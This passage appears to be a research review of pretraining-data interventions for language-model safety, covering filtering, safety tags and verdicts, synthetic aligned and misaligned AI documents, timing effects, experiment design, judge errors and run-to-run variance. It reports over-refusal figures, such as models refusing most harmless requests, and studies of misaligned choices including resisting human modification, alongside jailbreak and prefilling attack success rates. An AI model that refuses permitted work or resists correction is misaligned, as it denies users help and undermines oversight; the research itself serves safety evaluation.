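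The filtered model's results don't fit neatly into a division between knowledge and behavior, because filtering improved a behavioral score by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. This may be because the test requires the model to predict what an AI assistant would do, and what people say about AI is a kind of knowledge. On a personality test, however, the filtered model showed more signs of traits such as narcissism than the model trained on ordinary data. The researchers attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers toward chance.

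None of the four models in the main comparison combines the filter with either kind of document. Tice and colleagues report separately that filtering plus aligned documents worked about as well as aligned documents alone, so the filter seems to add little to those documents. The personality test does include a filtered model with misaligned documents. There is also no model with both kinds of document, and none with neutral documents about AI. A model with neutral documents would show how much of the benefit comes from the good behavior in the text.

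The closest thing to such a control is a set of classic stories rewritten to include a friendly AI. The stories, 880 million tokens in total, helped far less than the aligned documents, so pleasant text about AI is apparently not enough. But the stories also had little to do with the situations in the test. The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven benchmarks by 4 points after post-training. Scores fell by 11 points on both PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and ARC Easy, a set of science questions.

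*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) adds two precautions for this kind of experiment. The researchers compared safety text with web text in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. Their safety corpus had only 219 million tokens, so the model saw much of it more than once. To check whether repetition was responsible for the effect, they trained another model on a single pass through the corpus, and it showed most of the effect. They also removed 196 of the 1,000 harmful requests they had taken from one benchmark for the test, because those requests overlapped with the safety text.

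### Putting safety comments into the text

Safety Reflection Pretraining, a method from Li, Tang and colleagues, inserts a safety verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words. An unsafe verdict names the type of harm and is followed by an end-of-text marker, so that the model learns to stop. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. In a full two-by-two design, they put verdicts in the pretraining data, the post-training data, both or neither.

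| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | ASR, prefilling attack | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 65% | 17% |
| Yes | No | 58% | 20% |
| No | Yes | 18% | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 6% | 41% |

Adding verdicts in post-training lowered the prefilling attack's success rate from 65% to 18%, and adding them in pretraining as well lowered it to 6%. Verdicts in pretraining alone helped little and made the model more vulnerable to GCG. Comparing only the model with no verdicts and the model with verdicts in both stages would have greatly overstated the effect of pretraining, because most of the reduction came from post-training.

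After fine-tuning on GSM8K (last column), the model with verdicts at both stages surprisingly complied with harmful requests more than twice as often as the model with none. Mathematics answers contain no verdicts, so the model may stop producing them. Mixing 200 examples from the original post-training data into the fine-tuning data cut the compliance rate to almost zero for all four models. Adding verdicts to the fine-tuning data brought it below 1% for both models whose post-training had included them. Both remedies are simple, but they require the developer to control how others fine-tune the model.

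This experiment doesn't test whether regular verdicts work better than the randomly placed tags of *Safety Pretraining*. The researchers compared their model with SafeLM, against which 61% of prefilling attacks succeeded. But SafeLM was trained on six times as many tokens from a different corpus and had different post-training. The publicly documented SafeLM-1.7B also seems to be a version without tags, so the comparison may not involve random tags. A fair test would train two models on the same corpus with the same verdicts, placed regularly for one and randomly for the other.

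A smaller experiment varied the spacing, using 360-million-parameter models and 25 billion tokens. With verdicts every 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 words, the prefilling attack succeeded 21%, 27%, 39% and 33% of the time. The GCG attack, tested on a set of requests called DirectHarm4, succeeded 4%, 30%, 24% and 6% of the time, so the widest spacing did nearly as well as the narrowest. The 100-word spacing gave the best results against both attacks, and the researchers conclude that denser verdicts are better, but the other three spacings show no steady trend. The spacing also changed in post-training as well as in pretraining.

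The measured benefit of labels can depend on the benchmark. Li, Chen and colleagues tested two older methods that label every sentence in pretraining with its toxicity. On Toxigen, the labeled models scored 19 and 22, compared with 41 for the clean model. On Real Toxicity Prompts, they scored 30 and 28, compared with 31. Minder and colleagues have tested the parts of a method of this kind most thoroughly, using variants that each change one feature of the inserted comments, such as their voice, their position or whether they follow harmful or harmless documents.

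### The main comparisons side by side

If a study gives no sign that pretraining was repeated, the table lists one apparent run. Changes are in percentages of answers, except for toxicity, which is scored from 0 to 100.

| Study | Intervention | Outcome | Change | Runs per recipe | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Filter weapons information | Correct answers on WMDP | 33.7 to 30.8 | Not stated | Other documents replaced those removed |
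| *Deep Ignorance* | Filter biological-threat text | Dangerous biology questions, options scored separately | Down to about chance | Apparently 1 | Some remaining text repeated |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Add 10% 4chan posts | Toxicity on Toxigen | +8.1 uncorrected, −11.4 after DPO | 2 | More tokens in total, more informal text |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | Rewrite harmful statements instead of filtering them | ASR, prefilling, artificial world | 31 to 43 | Apparently 1 | Rewritten text adds facts that the filter removes |
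| Tice and colleagues | Filter discussion of AI | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | 40 to 22 | 1 | Some remaining text repeated |
| Tice and colleagues | Add misaligned documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | 40 to 40 | 1 | About 1% more tokens, all synthetic |
| Tice and colleagues | Add aligned documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | 40 to 6 | 1 | About 1% more tokens, all synthetic |
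| Li, Tang and colleagues | Add verdicts in pretraining, with verdicts in post-training for both models | ASR, prefilling | 18 to 6 | Apparently 1 | End-of-text markers after unsafe passages |

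## How timing and post-training change the effect of the data

Most of the experiments described so far introduced an intervention at one point in training and followed it with one kind of post-training. Three groups have varied the timing and tested their models at several later stages, and they found that the effect of the same kind of text can shrink, grow or reverse. A result like "rephrasing lowers ASR by 10 points" therefore holds only for a particular start time and kind of post-training, even if the researchers mention neither.

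### Starting the same interventions later

Sam and colleagues used the same data sets, model size and 600 billion training tokens as *Safety Pretraining* but varied when the interventions entered training. They added the interventions at the start (0%) or after training on safe text alone for 20% or 60% of the tokens. A model labeled "100%" saw only safe text throughout. They ran the series once with all the interventions and once with all except the tags.

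They tested the models with ordinary sampling, and also with the tag-avoiding SafeBeam search where the data included tags. They plot the attack success rates but don't state the values, so the table gives only the best start times.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of the base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| ASR after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| ASR after GSM8K fine-tuning | 0% or 20% | 0% |
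| ASR under the GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |
| Over-refusal | Early starts slightly better | Late starts slightly better |

The best time to start depends on how the developer generates answers and, with SafeBeam, also on the attack. SafeBeam works only if the model has learned which text gets the tag, so more training on tags plausibly helps. Consistent with this, simple classifiers were best at separating safe from harmful text when they used activations from models that had seen tags from the beginning.

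The advantage of a delayed start under ordinary sampling is less certain. After GSM8K fine-tuning, Sam and colleagues favor a start at 20% to 60% in their abstract, about 20% in their results section, and 0% or 20% in their conclusion. The differences between these starts are probably small. The shaded bands in the ASR plots reflect only repeated sampling, so they can't show whether a second training run would rank the starts in the same order. A caption for the classifier results mentions five training runs, but judging by the appendix, these were probably runs of the small classifiers.

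Sam and colleagues also acknowledge that timing is confounded with amount, because a model that starts later sees less of the intervention data. If the mix stays constant after the start, the 0% model trains on two and a half times as much intervention data as the 60% model. An experimenter could give every model the same number of intervention tokens, but those tokens would then make up a larger share of the text in the shorter period. Since the total and the concentration can't both stay constant, separating the effect of timing from that of amount requires varying each of them across models.

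### Late documents about AI behavior

Tice and colleagues also tested adding their synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems much later in training. They trained one model on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread throughout training. They trained another on 500 million tokens during midtraining, the last 9% of training, and a third on the same 500 million in an extra stage that made up the final 1%.

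Among base models, inserting the documents later had a larger effect. After post-training the order was different. The model with documents throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model with documents in the final 1%. With one run per recipe, a 2-point difference is too small to trust. But adding a tenth as much text at the end had nearly the same effect, and it lowered the score on ARC Easy, one of the benchmarks where scores had fallen most, by 2 points instead of 11.

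Post-training reversed the effect of documents about badly behaved AI systems when a model saw them throughout pretraining. On the article questions, the base model trained on these documents made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model, but after identical post-training it made fewer. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes the behavior easier to correct, the same explanation Li, Chen and colleagues gave for forum posts. But when Tice and colleagues inserted such documents late, they found increases in misalignment that lasted through post-training.

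The model with aligned documents became slightly worse during post-training, though it remained far better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch of topics, since their documents were about deception and power-seeking, whereas the safety conversations in post-training were mostly about misuse and toxicity. The text used in the last stretch of pretraining can also affect how much post-training changes a model. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the same further training reduced refusals by different amounts depending on that text.

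### Matching early and late insertion

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* offers the most carefully matched comparison of timing. Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution of 35 articles describing the values they wanted an assistant to have. Using these articles as a guide, a language model then wrote first-person reflections on 51 million documents, about 10% of the corpus. The researchers chose every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. They inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, after the same marker that would later open the assistant's turn in conversations. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

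They trained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

| Model | Harmful documents | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Included | None |
| Filtered | Masked | None |
| Early | Included | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Included | Only in the last stage |
| Early and late | Included | Throughout, then again in the last stage |

All the models received the same documents in the same order. For the filtered model, the researchers left the harmful documents in place and masked the loss, so the model's errors on those tokens did not affect its weights. Deleting the documents would have moved every later document into a different batch. To keep the reflections from disturbing the rest of a document, the researchers also prevented the model from using a reflection when predicting the text after it, and they gave that text the same position numbers it would have had without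 the reflection.

Inserting reflections only into the last 10% of the text would have given the late model far fewer reflections than the early model, so Minder and colleagues reused all the annotated documents in the last stage and trained only on the reflections in them. They report that the early and late models learned from exactly the same set of tokens.

Some differences remain. The late model read the annotated documents twice, and its last stage took almost 73,000 steps, versus about 25,000 for the stage it replaced. It needed more steps because each annotated document took up a whole training sequence, most of it padding or masked text. The model with both early and late reflections had the same long stage, which helps in interpreting the results.

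### Values and jailbreaks give different answers

Minder and colleagues used 678 questions, each with one acceptable answer out of four, to test whether the models had learned the constitution. After post-training, the early model chose the acceptable answer 66.7% of the time and the plain model 55.2%. The late reflections had very little effect.

A second test used moral dilemmas that the training data never targeted. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep access. The researchers audited the benchmark's labels, found only 43% clearly correct, and used only those dilemmas. The early model chose risky options about 18 points less often than the plain model and 19 points less often than the late one. But the plain model did best on dilemmas about resisting human attempts to modify the AI, a category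 many safety researchers would especially not want to see get worse.

Adding reflections late was enough to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. All three models with reflections had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the plain and filtered models, and the two with late reflections had a lower ASR than the model with only early reflections. The researchers suspect that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals learned in post-training. The longer last stage could also have contributed. But it can't easily explain the late-only model's poor results on values, because the model with both early and late reflections went through the same stage and did well on them.

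The choice of attacks also affected how early and late insertion compared. In a preliminary report on models with 1.7 billion parameters, Minder and colleagues concluded that early insertion was better against jailbreaks. Most of the attacks in that report rarely succeeded against any model, and a reader pointed out that the difference came mainly from one benchmark, where the success rates were 0% and 6%. The full paper added harder attacks, and late insertion then did at least as well as early insertion, even at the smaller size.

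Tice and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the finding that late insertion does little to improve values. This may be because their documents described situations much like those in their test, while the dilemmas in the other experiment were unlike anything in its reflections. But late reflections also failed to help with questions about the constitution itself, even though the reflections cited it constantly. The experiments also differ in many other ways, including post-training, so the cause remains unclear.

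### Post-training that matches the pretraining data

Minder and colleagues post-trained their models on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them about safety. The language model that had written the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers, with the same constitution in its instructions. For comparison, they post-trained other copies of their models on the same requests paired with the original answers from public data sets.

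The early model's advantage in the dilemmas appeared only with the matched answers, which is an interaction between pretraining and post-training. A study using only the original answers would have found almost no benefit from the reflections in the dilemmas. The matched answers also made every model safer against jailbreaks, and they cut the attack success rate of the model with both early and late reflections from 39% to 12%.

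Testing only base models would also have hidden most of the effect. Before post-training, the early model was 2.8 points better than the plain one on both the constitution questions and the dilemmas. After matched post-training, the gaps were 11.5 and 18.2 points, respectively. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, by contrast, had a very large effect on the base model.

At least some of what the early model learned from the reflections in pretraining carried over directly, so the reflections did more than make the values easier to learn from the matched conversations. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution and then asking questions for which that article was relevant. The early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, while the plain model never did.

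They also varied the share of safety conversations from 0% to 60%. A small share greatly reduced ASR, but raising the share beyond 5% brought little further benefit. The share had hardly any effect on the value tests, and the early model remained ahead at every setting.

Further training on harmless data again affected values and refusals differently. After training on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education data set, ASR on plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Both value scores also got worse, but the models with early reflections still scored better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety conversations brought ASR back to about 2% for all five models. This experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that early training makes safe values harder to remove, but it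 doesn't support the same idea for refusals.

### Larger gains in larger models

The researchers trained the same five variants at a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The table shows how much better the early model did than the plain one, in percentage points.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
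| Moral dilemmas | 2 | 18 |
| Constitution questions, hard subset | 6 | 18 |
| Constitution questions, all | 11 | 11.5 |

The gain in jailbreak resistance also stayed roughly constant. On the dilemmas, however, reflections looked nearly useless in the smaller experiment, so screening interventions on small models could rule out useful ones.

These results don't establish a trend with model size. The larger models also trained on five times as much text and had a somewhat different architecture, so their larger gain may not be due to parameter count. The comparison covers only two scales, apparently with one run per variant at each, and the confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs. An 18-point gain is probably too large to be run-to-run variation alone, but the size of the increase from 2 to 18 points is much less certain.

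### Changing one feature of the reflections

At the smaller scale, Minder and colleagues also trained seven versions of the early model, each with one change.

| Change | Constitution questions | Jailbreak resistance | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person reflections | Close to plain | Slightly better than plain | |
| Summaries instead of reflections | Close to plain | Slightly better than plain | |
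| Loss masked on harmful documents | Close to plain | Slightly better than plain | |
| Reflections at the end of documents | Clearly worse than standard | Marginally worse than standard | Slightly better than standard |
| Explanations of refusals instead of reflections | Worse than standard | Worse than standard | Better than standard |
| Reflections on harmless documents only | Worse than standard | Worse than standard | |
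| Reflections on harmful documents only | Worse than standard | Worse than standard | |

The summaries are a useful control because they add clean synthetic text without any moral judgment. They did little to improve the constitution score, so the reflections' benefit on that score seems to depend on their content and not just on their quality as text.

Each comparison changes one thing and keeps everything else at its standard setting. Placing reflections at the end and replacing them with explanations of refusals each helped on the dilemmas, but no model had both changes, so we don't know whether the two gains would add up, overlap or cancel out. The gains might also be noise, because all five main variants scored within about 4 points of one another on the dilemmas at this scale.

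Comparing these versions with the main variants does show the effects of some combinations. The plain model, the filtered model, the standard early model and the version with masked harmful documents form a two-by-two design, with masking on or off and reflections on or off. These are their scores on the constitution questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| | No reflections | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
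| Trained on harmful documents | 26% | 37% |
| Harmful documents masked | 30% | Close to 26% |

Masking the harmful documents removed nearly all of the reflections' benefit. In models trained without reflections, masking made little difference, and the 4-point rise could easily be chance. If this holds up in repeated runs, a developer who tested filtering and reflections separately and then adopted both would lose most of the reflections' benefit on this score. The models with reflections only on harmless or only on harmful documents could form a similar two-by-two comparison with the plain and standard models.

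Minder and colleagues also tested SafeLM, the model from the *Safety Pretraining* project. It had a lower ASR than any of their versions at this scale, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for theirs. When they gave SafeLM's base model the same post-training as their own versions, its over-refusal fell to 17.3% and its ASR rose. Only the post-training had changed, so the refusal dialogues in SafeLM's pretraining data can't be the sole cause of its over-refusal.

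## Turning a data recipe into factors and outcomes

Many of the open questions about the experiments so far come from decisions the researchers made before training. For example, they used the word "tagging" for several changes at once, or measured ASR at a stage where every model scored close to zero. A developer can avoid most of these problems while planning the experiment, before paying for compute.

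*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines an effect of data as a measurable change in behavior after a controlled modification of the data. The modification doesn't have to be the only cause of the behavior or eliminate it. Each effect is defined relative to a particular modification, so the developer has to say exactly what differs between the two models being compared.

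### Splitting bundled interventions

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model can name the capital of France because it was trained on documents that mention both "France" and "Paris". As Nadkarni and colleagues point out, the researcher could edit a few words in each of these documents or replace the documents entirely. Both changes break the link between the names, but replacing the documents also removes everything else the model could learn from them. If the model then gets the capital wrong, the missing link is only one possible reason.

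Tagging, as Maini and colleagues practiced it, is a bundle of three changes at different stages.

| Part of the bundle | Stage | Cost of testing a model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tags inserted into harmful text | Pretraining | A new pretraining run |
| Tagged examples, about 10% of the instruction-tuning data | Post-training | Another round of post-training |
| SafeBeam, the tag-avoiding search | Answering | Generating the answers again |

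The last two parts are easy to switch on and off. From one tagged base model, a developer can make two assistants, one with tagged examples in its post-training and one without, and test each with and without SafeBeam, so as not to mistake the effect of SafeBeam's search for an effect of the pretraining data.

Rephrasing also combines two separate choices, whether to keep the original text and whether to include a rewritten version. Maini and colleagues made the refusal dialogues from more harmful pages than those they used for the rephrased text, so the two differ in topic as well as form. A designed experiment should make both from the same documents.

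Not every detail of a recipe needs to be a factor. Maini and colleagues tried placing tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. Someone repeating the experiment could fix the rate at 5% and report that choice. Each additional on/off factor doubles the number of configurations, so a factor is worth adding only if knowing its effect might change what the developer does.

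### Combinations that cannot exist

Treating filtering, tagging, rephrasing and refusal data as four on/off factors gives 16 configurations, but at most 12 of them are distinct. Filtering removes the documents that would be tagged, so the four configurations with both filtering and tagging on are the same as the four with filtering on and tagging off.

Including them also distorts the averages. Suppose tags lower ASR by 10 points whenever the harmful documents are present. When the filter removes those documents, the tags cannot have any effect. The tags' main effect, averaged over both filter settings, is then 5 points, which makes them look half as useful as they are.

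The solution is to treat the handling of the original harmful documents as one factor with three levels: kept, kept with tags, or removed. Rephrased versions and refusal data are two more factors, each absent or present, so crossing all three gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 configurations.

| Configuration | Original harmful documents | Rephrased versions | Refusal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | Absent | Absent |
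| 2 | Kept | Absent | Present |
| 3 | Kept | Present | Absent |
| 4 | Kept | Present | Present |
| 5 | Kept with tags | Absent | Absent |
| 6 | Kept with tags | Absent | Present |
| 7 | Kept with tags | Present | Absent |
| 8 | Kept with tags | Present | Present |
| 9 | Removed | Absent | Absent |
| 10 | Removed | Absent | Present |
| 11 | Removed | Present | Absent |
| 12 | Removed | Present | Present |

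The first four models in the *Safety Pretraining* series correspond roughly to configurations 1, 9, 11 and 12. Configuration 3 is the model that the series lacked. Adding moral education text as a fourth factor would double the number of configurations to 24.

The three levels allow three comparisons. Comparing configurations 5 to 8 with 1 to 4 gives the effect of tags, and comparing 9 to 12 with 1 to 4 gives the effect of removal. A developer who has already ruled out leaving harmful text unmarked would compare 5 to 8 with 9 to 12. The four SafeLM checkpoints that form a square probably allow only this last comparison. If the harmful pages were put back for the tagged models, switching on tags in those checkpoints both restores the documents and tags them, which is a move from configuration 11 to 7 or from 12 to 8.

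A developer can use both removal and tagging if they apply to different text, for example by removing the worst documents and tagging the milder ones. Each band of severity then needs its own three-level factor, which raises the total to 36.

### What replaces the removed text

Suppose each model trains on 100 billion tokens, and 8 billion of these are harmful. Removing them leaves a gap, and there are three ways to deal with it.

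| Choice | What changes besides the harmful text | When the comparison is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some of the remaining text | The model sees some safe documents twice | The developer has no more data |
| Add new safe text | The model learns from 8 billion tokens on other topics | The developer has a larger pool to draw on |
| Train on 92 billion tokens | The model gets 8% less training | The developer would rather save the compute |

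Each choice measures a different effect, so two studies of the same filter could disagree just because they chose differently. Minder and colleagues masked the loss on harmful documents, which is a version of the shorter run that leaves the other text in place.

New text should also resemble the text it replaces in ways that don't matter for safety. A filter for biological threats removes a lot of ordinary science, and that loss alone could lower a model's biology scores. *Deep Ignorance* avoided this when midtraining its weakly filtered model by putting back flagged documents that a classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

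If the rephrased versions amount to 10 billion tokens and the refusal dialogues to 2 billion, adding both means either training for longer or giving up 12 billion tokens of other text. One way to control for this is to divide the 100 billion tokens into fixed slots: 80 billion for text that every model shares, 8 billion for the harmful documents, 10 billion for rephrased versions and 2 billion for refusals. When a component is absent, the same ordinary safe web text fills its slot. All twelve models then train for equally long, and any two differ only in the slots where their levels differ.

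### A control for synthetic text

Fixed slots do not separate the effect of the added text's safety content from any general benefit of synthetic text. In the timing experiment by Sam and colleagues, the model trained with interventions from the start answered 12.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. They attribute the general improvement in ability to efficient learning from high-quality synthetic data. Such a model might also learn more from the safety examples in post-training.

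A thirteenth model can test for this. It is like configuration 12, but neutral synthetic text of equal length replaces the rephrased versions and the refusals. Comparing this control with configuration 9 gives the effect of synthetic text in general, and comparing it with configuration 12 gives the effect of the safety content.

Harmless pages rewritten with the same templates can replace the rephrased versions, but it is harder to find a neutral replacement for refusal dialogues. A dialogue in which one speaker asks for something harmless and the other helps trains the model to comply. Conversations in which nobody asks for anything, such as two people comparing their holidays, are probably a better choice.

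Two experiments by Baines and colleagues show how much the choice of control matters. In one, they trained the control models on unrelated documents from an ordinary pretraining mix, matched for the number of tokens. This rules out the amount of training as an explanation, but not the style of synthetic text. In the other, they started with synthetic documents about rules for an AI and replaced those that showed the AI following two particular rules with descriptions of the same behavior, equal in length. The benefit for those two rules shrank in both models tested, so the demonstrations had contributed something beyond their topic and synthetic style.

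### Fixing everything else

Any difference between configurations that isn't a factor can produce a false effect. All twelve models should therefore be post-trained on the same conversations in the same order. Tagged examples should go to all of the models or none. Alternatively, the developer can post-train every base model both with and without them and treat their presence as another factor.

Small details of format matter as well. When Minder and colleagues tested their models with the plain word "assistant" instead of the special marker from post-training, all five refused much less often, and the models with reflections had the largest drop. A difference in format between two configurations could easily outweigh the effect of the data.

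The developer should test all the models with ordinary sampling. SafeBeam needs a model that has learned the tag, so with standard post-training it makes sense only for configurations 5 to 8. The developer should also test those configurations with a search that ignores the tags.

The classifier that decides which documents are harmful also has to stay fixed, because it defines what "removed" means. A filter can still let target documents through, as *DETER* (2026) found when it used medical text as a test case. The threshold with the best F1 score (a standard balance between missing target documents and flagging others) would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. *DETER* instead removed the highest-scoring documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens, because a model can learn a good deal about a subject from the few documents that get through.

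For the twelve configurations, the developer should run the classifier once and use the same saved list of harmful documents for removing, tagging, rephrasing and writing refusals. If tagging and removal used different lists, comparing them would partly measure the difference between the lists. Hand-checking a sample of the documents the classifier didn't flag would show how much it missed.

### Choosing outcomes in advance

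| Outcome | When to measure it |
|---|---|
| ASR | As a base model, after post-training, and after benign fine-tuning |
| Over-refusal | After post-training and after benign fine-tuning |
| Harmful knowledge | As a base model and after post-training |
| General ability | As a base model and after post-training |

With this many measurements, some differences will look convincing by chance. If a developer makes 20 independent comparisons and nothing has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It is therefore best to name one main outcome before training and treat the others as supporting evidence.

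Attack success rate (ASR) after benign fine-tuning is a reasonable main outcome because it can still differ between the models. Maini and colleagues measured an ASR of 44% for the standard base model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one, but both rates were near zero after post-training.

An ASR near zero can also make two interventions appear to interact. Suppose the rate is 12% with neither intervention and 2% with either one alone. If their effects added up, the rate with both would be −8%, which is impossible. The two will therefore seem to overlap however well they work together. Harder attacks avoid this problem, as long as no configuration's ASR is close to 0% or 100%.

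Harmless requests on the same themes as the harmful ones are the most informative test of over-refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such pairs after disguising the text with look-alike characters. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless requests, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones. The difference between the two rates, which the paper calls the harm gap, was zero for Llama and 61 points for Qwen, although Llama would look safer on the harmful requests alone.

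The developer also has to decide how to count unusual answers. When Sam and colleagues scored responses to harmless requests, they put answers that broke off under SafeBeam in a separate category. It seems right to count these as over-refusal, because half an answer to a harmless question doesn't help the user much. Leaving them out would favor configurations 5 to 8.

A test of harmful knowledge can show whether filtering worked only if the unfiltered model has some of that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models just long enough to reach 50% on the biology questions. A much smaller model might do little better than guessing with or without the filter. If filtering leaves a score unchanged, the list of harmful documents may have missed the relevant ones, so it also helps to check whether the list covers the topics of the questions. Nadkarni and colleagues matched documents to test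 questions by shared terms and by search methods, and found that the matches did not fully explain what their models knew.

The same caution applies to general ability. The models in the *Safety Pretraining* series scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and between 18% and 21% on CommonsenseQA, which has five. These scores are close to chance, so neither test could have shown much loss of ability. ARC Easy and PIQA were better suited to models of this size, which scored around 76% on them.

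### Checking the judge

The judge's errors can hide part of a difference in ASR. Suppose the judge misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Two models with true rates of 40% and 20% will then score 35% and 20%, so the measured difference is 15 percentage points instead of 20.

The judge's errors are a bigger problem if their rates differ between models. Suppose two models both give harmful answers 5% of the time, and the judge misses 20% of those answers from each model, but wrongly flags 2% of one model's safe answers and 8% of the other's. The measured rates of harmful answers will be about 6% and 12%. This could easily happen in a data experiment, because the interventions change how models write. A model trained on refusal dialogues may describe a crime while explaining why it won't help, and some judges flag the answer because of the description.

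In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3 under the GCG attack. One of the researchers had labeled the answers by hand.

| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

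The HarmBench classifier, which Sam and colleagues also used, missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful answers, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The two classifiers therefore ranked the models in opposite orders, although the human labels show hardly any difference between the models.

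How partial answers are scored matters at least as much. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) had two language models sort 35,005 answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Their labels matched on 89.1% of the answers, but the two sets of counts give very different success rates.

| What counts as a success | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
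| Full compliance only | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Full or partial compliance | 13.0% | 19.6% |

A developer should choose this rule before seeing any results, especially since rephrased text may teach a model to give cautious partial answers. It is even better to report both versions.

Larsen also found that the Claude judge sometimes labeled identical answers differently. Among prompts to which a model had given the same answer five times, the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B but 9 of 154 with Qwen2.5 7B. The judge used random sampling, and turning that off should reduce the problem. Random sampling in the tested model can also change the label a prompt gets. At a temperature of 1, a common setting for random sampling, the label from one answer per prompt matched the majority label from five answers 90% of the time, and the label from three answers matched it 95% of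 the time.

Human labels can correct some of these errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) proposes multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. If a judge flags 30% of answers and people confirm 60% of those, the corrected rate is 18%. The correction doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed, and it needs a separate precision estimate for each configuration, because the judges' accuracy varied with the model under test. The paper's finding that judges did little better than a coin flip comes from difficult cases, since another judge had already flagged every answer in the data set. On a normal mix with many obvious refusals, the judges would do much better.

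Labeling a random sample of answers from all twelve models would take a lot of work, because at a low ASR most answers are plain refusals. A more efficient method is to run several automatic judges and have people label the answers on which the judges disagree, without telling the labelers which model wrote each answer. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the eight judges disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human labeler considered harmful. Labeling a small random sample of the remaining answers would show whether the judges make the same mistakes.

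## How much identical training runs differ

If a developer trains two models on the same data recipe, their attack success rates (ASRs) will differ by chance. Most of the experiments described so far used only one model per recipe, so they can't measure this variation. An experiment with 150 models now gives a reasonable estimate of it, at least for small models.

### Where the variation comes from

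| Source | What differs | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | The tokens the model happens to pick | More requests, or more answers per request |
| Judge | The labels given to similar answers | Human labels, or several judges |
| Post-training | The order of the training examples | Post-training the same base model again |
| Pretraining | The initial weights, the order of the data and small rounding errors | Pretraining again |

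Sampling alone changes many individual results. Larsen tested four models on 876 harmful requests, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels under different settings. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, 5% to 12% of the labels changed between repeats, partly because of small differences in GPU arithmetic and partly because of the judge that labeled the responses.

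These changes mostly cancel out in an average over many requests, and so do a judge's random mistakes. Adding requests doesn't remove the judge's systematic mistakes. It also doesn't help with the last two rows of the table, because every answer still comes from the same trained model.

### An experiment with 150 models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the last two sources of variation directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on 25 data recipes that differ in their sources, filters and mixtures. For each recipe, they took three 1-billion-parameter base models, each trained on 100 billion tokens with a different pretraining seed. They then post-trained each base model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 assistants.

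Each assistant gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 harmful requests designed to get around refusals. The judge model WildGuard classified each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers define a model's mean vulnerability as the average share of its answers that were not refusals. This is close to an attack success rate (ASR), but it also counts answers that neither refuse nor help.

They split the variance in mean vulnerability across the 150 models into three parts.

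| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% | 3.5 |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% | 2.7 |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% | 2.1 |

About half of the variance came from chance differences between models trained on the same recipe. The intervals are wide and overlap, so it isn't certain that the recipe matters more than the pretraining run. The shares of variance are corrected for the judge's errors, which changes them by only a point or two. The standard deviations are on the judge's own scale.

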